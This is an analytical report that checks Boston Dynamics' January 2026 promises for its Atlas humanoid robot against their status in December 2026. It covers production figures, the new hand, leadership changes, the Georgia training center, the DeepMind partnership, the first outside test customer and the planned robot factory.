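| Promise of 5 January 2026 | Due | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
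|---|---|---|---|
| Start building the product Atlas | Immediately | The company says it has started; former employees put output at about four robots a month | Met, on a small scale |
| Open a training center in Georgia | 2026 | Pilot operation from June, full operation from September | Met |
| Send a fleet to the training center | 2026 | Several robots are training there; no published total | In progress |
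| Send a fleet to Google DeepMind | 2026 | No public confirmation | Unverifiable |
| Run DeepMind's AI models on Atlas | No date | No public result | Unverifiable |
| Add new customers | Early 2027 | One chipmaker has agreed to test Atlas | Not yet due |
| Build a factory for 30,000 robots a year | 2028 | Site still undecided in August | In progress |
| Sort parts at the Georgia car plant | 2028 | Robots are practising | Not yet due |
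| Assemble parts | 2030 | New hand presented in October | Not yet due |

### The robot for sale

The product version of Atlas is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms, according to Boston Dynamics' product page, *Atlas*. It has 56 degrees of freedom and cameras that cover all directions. Its IP67 rating means that dust can't get in and that it should survive briefly under a metre of water.

The product page lists the advertised 50 kilograms as Atlas's "instant" lifting capacity and gives a "sustained" capacity of only 30, a distinction the launch press release left out. Hyundai says the prototype could lift more than 32 kilograms but doesn't say for how long. If it could sustain that, the product version may be no stronger in continuous work than the prototype that walked on stage. This year the product version lifted a refrigerator weighing more than 45 kilograms, which was within the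 instant limit but well above the sustained one.

The battery lasts about four hours, and The Decoder reports that Atlas can change it in under three minutes. Battery changes would take up only about 1% of the robot's time, not counting the walk to the charging station. But they have to work almost every time. A robot working around the clock would need about six changes a day, so if 1% of them failed in a fleet of 25,000 robots, about 1,500 robots would get stuck every day.

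The product version is also meant to be much easier to repair than a research robot. The company told Crowe that a customer can replace any limb on site in under five minutes, and that it will train and certify customers' maintenance staff.

Some of the software may also have been less finished than the launch suggested. In January, Boston Dynamics wrote that Atlas "easily connects" to the computer systems that factories use to manage production. On its product page, the company uses the future tense, writing that customers "will be able to integrate Atlas" into its fleet software.

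### Three fingers or four?

Hyundai Motor Group described the product version's hand as a "three-fingered gripper" in its exhibition guide, but Crowe reported a "new four-fingered hand". The prototype's hands did have three fingers, as heise online's *Three-finger gripper* reports. Hyundai may have reused the description of the older hand or counted the new one's fingers without the thumb.

The robot's 56 degrees of freedom suggest that Crowe was right. In October 2026 Boston Dynamics presented a hand with four fingers, including the thumb, and 13 degrees of freedom, up from seven in the previous hand. Two of these hands would account for 26 of the 56, leaving 30 for the rest of the body. That would fit a common humanoid layout of seven joints in each arm, six in each leg and four in the torso and neck. Two of the older hands would leave 42, which would be unusually many. The January figure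 therefore probably included the hand that the company described nine months later.

Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics designed Atlas's old hands to grasp many kinds of object and the new ones to manipulate them. Grasping a drill, for example, means holding it, while manipulating it also means shifting the grip and pulling the trigger. The thumb has four degrees of freedom and each finger has three. The thumb can pinch against any of the fingers and slide its tip across them.

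Pressure sensors cover the fingertips and the palm, so the hand can detect light contact that might not register as force on the joints. All the joints use the same type of actuator. The engineers also made the hand easy to simulate accurately so that they could train it by reinforcement learning, the method they use for the robot's balance. Jackowski left out a little finger because it would add cost, bulk and another part that could break, but wouldn't let the hand do much more.

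The hand is about the size of a large human one and can carry more than 45 kilograms. Boston Dynamics says it can use drills, grinders, nail guns and welding torches. Tool use matters more for the 2030 assembly promise than for the 2028 parts-sorting promise, because sorting mostly means picking things up and putting them down. The evidence is a company video, and Europa Press doesn't report how often Atlas succeeds with the tools.

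### How many robots has the company built?

Boston Dynamics promised in January to start production at its Boston headquarters "immediately", and later wrote in its history of Atlas that it was "already manufacturing" the product version. The company gave no production figures in either statement.

*C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics* (Jones, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, is the best outside evidence. Former employees said the company was making roughly four Atlas robots a month. A spokesperson replied that it was "currently switching from the prototype to the production version" and quickly increasing capacity. That was on 1 May, almost four months after production was supposed to begin. Both statements can be true if the company built its first few product robots in January and the changeover took months. The former employees may have reasons to be critical and may not know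 what happened after they left.

If output had stayed at four a month, the company would have built 48 robots in the year. It announced in January that all deployments for 2026 were "already fully committed", but that may not have been many robots, and they were going to the company's owner and its research partner.

In June, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a $100 million investment in a larger building in Waltham, near Boston, where it will make robots, train workers and do research. It expected to move in gradually from the middle of 2027. Amanda McMaster, then the interim chief executive, said the site would give the company the space to "launch our third robot platform this decade". The first two are presumably Spot and Stretch, so she seems to have thought the real launch of Atlas was still to come. The same announcement calls Atlas "currently in development", but that is weaker evidence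 because the phrase is from a standard company description already used in January.

### A new chief executive

Several of the people responsible for these promises left the company soon after it made them. Robert Playter, the chief executive, announced his departure on 10 February, five weeks after the stage demonstration. *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down* (Wessling, 2026) reports that he had joined in 1994, had run the company since 2019 and planned to retire. McMaster, the finance chief, took over temporarily. The chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer also left.

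Jones's sources said that the board had pushed the executives out because Boston Dynamics' lead over its competitors was shrinking, and that the company was under pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai faster. The company said only that the changes would help it prepare for mass production. It is impossible to tell from these accounts whether Playter chose to leave, but both the sources and the company connect the changes to the shift from research to manufacturing.

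Rohit Prasad, previously a senior vice president at Amazon and head scientist for its voice assistant, Alexa, became chief executive on 7 October. Pearl (2026) notes in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* that his background is mainly in AI rather than robotics, although Alexa did involve putting AI into a physical product. The appointment makes sense if the company thinks its main problem is now teaching Atlas many different jobs, but it less obviously helps with building thousands of robots. Jackowski, who introduced Atlas on stage, stayed and became chief product and technology officer.

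### The training center in Georgia

The Robotics Metaplant Application Center, on the grounds of Hyundai Motor Group's car factory near Savannah, opened on time. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that a pilot phase began in June and that the center was fully in operation from 22 September.

The center contains car bodies, shelves and workbenches laid out much like a real production site. Atlas practices preparing materials and sorting parts into assembly order there, and Hyundai tests the robot's performance before sending it to a production line. So although the center is at a factory, a robot training there isn't yet doing factory work.

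Hyundai wants to make the center about ten times larger, but reports differ on when. WardsAuto reported that Hyundai Motor's chief executive, José Muñoz, said at an investor day in August that this would happen by the end of 2026. By September the company was planning to build the larger facility in 2027, according to Lee, and IT之家 also gives 2027 for the move. Either the plan slipped by some months or WardsAuto misunderstood the date.

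Outsiders have less evidence of how well the robots are learning. Lee's pictures came from Hyundai, and the film of two robots moving around a car was made jointly with Boston Dynamics and Hyundai. The film does show that more than one robot had arrived. The best independent look at Atlas in a factory is still the *60 Minutes* visit, which took place before CES and involved the prototype.

### What came of the DeepMind partnership?

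In January, Boston Dynamics and DeepMind said they would combine Atlas with Gemini Robotics, DeepMind's family of AI models for robots. These include vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and written instructions and produce movements. Boston Dynamics (2026) expected joint research to begin "in the coming months" at both companies, but gave no date for results. Alberto Rodriguez said Boston Dynamics needed a partner to help it develop new vision-language-action models for such complex robots.

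DeepMind has made progress on its side. It released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described the aim as whole-body control, fine dexterity and teamwork. DeepMind's earlier models had mostly moved a robot's upper body for tabletop jobs. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new model could make a humanoid walk, crouch and keep its balance while handling objects. DeepMind's own figures showed that robots were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented another version as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model.

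The summer's demonstrations used a competitor's humanoid, Apollo 2 from the American company Apptronik, and a pair of robot arms from Franka, according to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 Can Now Do Your Chores* (Park, 2026). It is unclear whether Atlas has run either model. Constantin reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new robot in a few hours, so the companies should have been able to try it on Atlas fairly soon after the robots arrived. They may have done so privately, or DeepMind may have received its robots late.

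The partnership's one visible effect on personnel came before the announcement. Aaron Saunders stepped down as chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics in November 2025 and joined DeepMind to lead robot hardware engineering. His close knowledge of Atlas could help the joint research, and it could also help DeepMind work with other robot makers.

### The first customer outside Hyundai

On 17 November 2026, Boston Dynamics announced that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries would test Atlas. The body of The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) says the tests will begin early in 2027, but its headline says the robot has already been "deployed" to a semiconductor factory, and a photo caption says testing is underway.

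The text is probably right, and the project it describes is modest. GlobalFoundries wants to find out which jobs a humanoid could do in a chip factory and what conditions it would need, then start training Atlas on specific tasks. The article doesn't mention a purchase. If the tests start on time, they will fit the promise of additional customers in early 2027, but only if "customer" is used loosely.

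GlobalFoundries has used Boston Dynamics' Spot robots at its plant in Vermont for more than four years. Two more at its Singapore plant have carried out over 90,000 inspections since April, with a mission success rate of 99%. Buyers would need a figure like this for Atlas. Even 99% would fall short of the 99.7% that Rodriguez gives for factory lines, and Spot has been on sale since 2020. Spot also has an easier job, because it can often repeat a failed inspection later, while a wrongly sorted part can hold up a car.

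Hyundai and Boston Dynamics are also talking to companies in aerospace, logistics, food and life sciences. Many of them already use Spot or Stretch, so Boston Dynamics can offer Atlas to people who have seen its other robots work. Talks don't commit these companies to using Atlas, however, and GlobalFoundries was the first of them to agree to a test.

### A factory for 30,000 robots a year

The largest promise, and the easiest to misread, is the robot factory. The January press release said it could make 30,000 *robots* a year, as part of a planned $26 billion investment in the United States. Crowe reported the figure as up to 30,000 *humanoids* a year by 2028. WardsAuto later wrote that the factory would make humanoids and other robots, so Atlas may account for only part of the total.

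Muñoz told investors in August that Hyundai had not yet chosen a site. Production was due to start in 2028, which left at most 28 months to choose one, build the factory and open it. In October, The Korea Daily reported that Hyundai "has built" the factory. This is almost certainly a mistake, because nine days earlier Lee had quoted a company official saying the group was still planning it.

Muñoz also said that customers had guaranteed the first 25,000 orders. Those customers are probably Hyundai and Kia themselves. Pearl cites a plan presented to investors in May, under which 25,000 of 30,000 humanoids would go to the group's own car plants and 5,000 to other buyers. The group has enough factories to use many robots, and its commitment makes it easier to justify building a production line, but the orders are not evidence that companies outside the group would buy Atlas.

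To make 30,000 robots a year, a factory has to finish 2,500 a month, which is 625 times the rate that the former employees reported for Atlas. Suppliers have to grow just as fast. *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (권, 2026), a Korean article on the plan, gives 2027 as the year by which the main components, including the cameras, computing unit, batteries and actuators, should be ready for mass production. A delay in these components would be an early sign that the 2028 date was at risk.

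As of late October, Hyundai still planned to have Atlas robots sorting parts at its Georgia plant in 2028 and assembling them by 2030. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company has little reason to give up a date that is still years away.

The business case also depends on a drop in production costs that hasn't happened yet. Pearl repeats expert estimates from the Korea Herald that one Atlas costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and that this could fall by nearly 80%, to $30,000, once the company has made 50,000 robots. Boston Dynamics says it cut the cost of some components by 60 to 80% in turning the prototype into a product, but the current estimate may already include those savings.
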